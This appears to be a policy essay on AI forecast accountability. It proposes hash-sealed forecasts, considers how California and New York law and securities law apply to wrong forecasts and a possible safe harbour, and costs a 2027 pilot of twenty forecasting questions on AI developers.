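A sealed forecast lets someone prove later what they predicted without revealing it now. It works like this:

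1. The evaluator writes the forecast in a file, for example "70% by 30 June", and adds a long random password.
2. A standard program called a hash function turns the file into a short code. Even a tiny change to the file would produce a completely different code.
3. The evaluator publishes the code.
4. After the deadline, the evaluator publishes the file. Anyone can run the program on it and check that the codes match.

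Without the password, a rival who guessed the wording could find the forecast by trying every whole percentage from 0 to 100 until one produced the published code.

An evaluator could cheat by sealing many forecasts and opening only the good ones. To prevent this, the host can require one file for the whole set and leave a copy with an archive or a lawyer, who opens it on a fixed date. The copy is also useful insurance in case AI finds a way to break the hash function. (The White House says recent discoveries by AI companies pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.)

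The main drawback of a sealed forecast is that nobody can act on it. If an embedded evaluator thinks a dangerous failure is 40% likely within three months, revealing that forecast a year later is not much help. A regulator such as the AI Office should therefore be able to read the forecast immediately, under the secrecy rules that already cover developers' documents.

The public scheme doesn't have to wait for any of this. Outsiders can publish their forecasts immediately, while insiders seal theirs on the same questions. Once both sets are open, the gap between their scores will show how much inside access improves the forecasts. If the gap is small, the host can give up inside access and avoid the secrecy and dependence that come with it.

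### What could follow from a bad record

The mildest consequence is a public explanation, like the letter the Bank of England's governor writes when inflation is too far from its target. A developer could agree to explain, within 30 days, any safety goal it missed and any event it had called at least 90% likely that didn't happen. California already gives companies the same time to justify changes to their frameworks. The developer wouldn't be admitting fault by explaining. It might point to a failed assumption on which the forecast was conditional, or show that outsiders had made the same mistake.

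Officials could also give a developer's forecasts less weight. If events that a company calls 80% likely happen only 60% of the time, over enough questions to rule out bad luck, officials can treat its next 80% forecast as roughly 60%. Before relying on a projection in a policy filing, officials could ask for the company's record on similar questions and for the shadow forecast.

Legislators don't need new powers to ask about a bad record. A dated comparison lets them ask something more specific than whether a company takes safety seriously, such as why it told investors a safety system would be ready in January when outsiders gave that a 25% chance, and what it knew at the time. A bad record would embarrass a company only if someone followed up, so the host should send its yearly results to the relevant committees.

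Legal penalties are the most serious possible consequence, but a forecast is rarely illegal just because it turns out to be wrong. Laws in California and New York forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their frontier models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also can't mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Both laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

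California's *Business and Professions Code* (2025) sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines are small for large developers, which New York defines as having at least $500 million in yearly revenue, or about $1 million every 18 hours. The fines also apply to a developer that breaks its own framework. This makes a promise in the framework easier to enforce than one in a blog post, which gives companies a reason to put fewer promises in the framework.

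Securities law can cost a company much more, because investors who lose money can sue over false or misleading statements that affected their decision to invest. A missed forecast alone wouldn't be enough, but a case would be stronger if internal documents showed that the company had announced a date it expected to miss. Shadow forecasts might help either side. For example, if informed outsiders were just as optimistic, the company could argue that its projection was reasonable.

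Consumer law is more relevant to claims about what a product can do now than to forecasts. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers. A company that sells an "AI researcher" that can't do research faces more legal risk than one that wrongly predicts a working one for 2028.

### Would legal risk silence developers?

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The commenter doesn't claim to know how courts would apply the law, but the concern is reasonable. A company can't mislead anyone with a forecast it never publishes, so a cautious lawyer will usually prefer that it publish nothing, even if it honestly estimates a 20% chance of disaster.

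California's lawmakers added the good-faith exception to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which should reduce this problem.

Since 1995, American securities law has had a broader safe harbour, which protects listed companies from being sued over their forecasts. It applies if a forecast comes with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the people suing can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false. It doesn't cover initial public offerings, when a developer may be most tempted to make exciting projections.

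A law on AI forecasts could borrow from both. It could protect any dated probability that a developer files with the host, along with its main assumptions, unless the developer didn't believe the number when filing it. It should not protect claims about the present, such as "we have met our goal", because the developer can check those before making them.

Publishing probabilities may already be legally safer for a company than making confident predictions. If a company says an event is 70% likely and it doesn't happen, the statement hasn't been proved false, whereas a company that said the event "will" happen has less room to defend itself. Company lawyers might therefore come to favor the probabilities that forecasters want.

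A safe harbour cannot compel developers to publish forecasts. If they still refuse to publish forecasts about dangerous capabilities, lawmakers could require them to file the forecasts confidentially, as the EU code does, and set a date for their release.

### A first-year pilot

A university panel could run a pilot of twenty questions in 2027, using only public information. That would be too few questions to show who forecasts better, but enough to test whether the questions can be settled and whether developers will cooperate.

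| Topic | Questions | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The White House accord and new laws | 6 | Will at least three of the six companies' auditors have published findings by 31 October 2027? | Published reports |
| Developers' safety goals | 5 | Will Anthropic complete a strong majority of its listed security improvements by 1 July 2027? | Verdict of five judges |
| Measured progress | 5 | Will METR's next estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving be above 1.9 times? | METR's report, or cancel if there is none by 30 November |
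| Openness | 2 | Will OpenAI publish new figures on its progress towards self-improving AI by 6 September 2027? | OpenAI's website |
| Major projections | 2 | Will AI be able to do a developer's AI research with only rare human involvement by 30 June 2027? | An evaluator with employee-like access |

In January, the staff would save the current text of every statement and draft the questions. They could also have the five judges rehearse by deciding whether the accord's December and January deadlines were met. The judges would have to decide, for example, whether a press release and an auditor's name are enough to prove that the company has hired an auditor, or whether they need to see a contract.

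Developers would receive the draft questions on 1 February and have two weeks to correct them and supply probabilities. On 1 March the panel would publish the final questions with two sets of forecasts, one made independently and one after discussion. It would update its forecasts in June and September. The judges would rule on each question within six weeks of its deadline, or of the last date for evidence if the question depends on a later report. The final scores would come out in late February 2028.

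The pilot needs an editor and a researcher working full time, and a half-time engineer to run the website and the AI agents that gather evidence. Twelve part-time forecasters would earn an average of £150 per question, with more for better Brier scores. At the OBR's cost per person, a plausible budget is:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 2.5 staff at £100,000 | £250,000 |
| 12 forecasters × 20 questions × £150 | £36,000 |
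| 5 judges at £4,000 | £20,000 |
| Legal advice and other costs | £30,000 |
| Total | £336,000 |

This comes to almost £17,000 per question, most of it for writing and settling the questions rather than forecasting. Later years should cost less per question, because the panel could reuse its wording and procedures.

The panel should also ask one government institute or embedded evaluator to submit sealed forecasts on five of the questions. Five questions are too few to show how much inside access improves accuracy, but the panel would learn whether a developer's lawyers will allow forecasts from people with that access.

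The panel should decide before it starts what would justify a second year. One reasonable test is that at least four of the five judges agree on 16 or more of the 20 questions and at least two developers supply their own probabilities. If the judges disagree more often than that, the panel should improve its questions before adding new ones. If no developer supplies a probability, the panel can still publish its own forecasts, but it would be scoring companies on probabilities they never gave.
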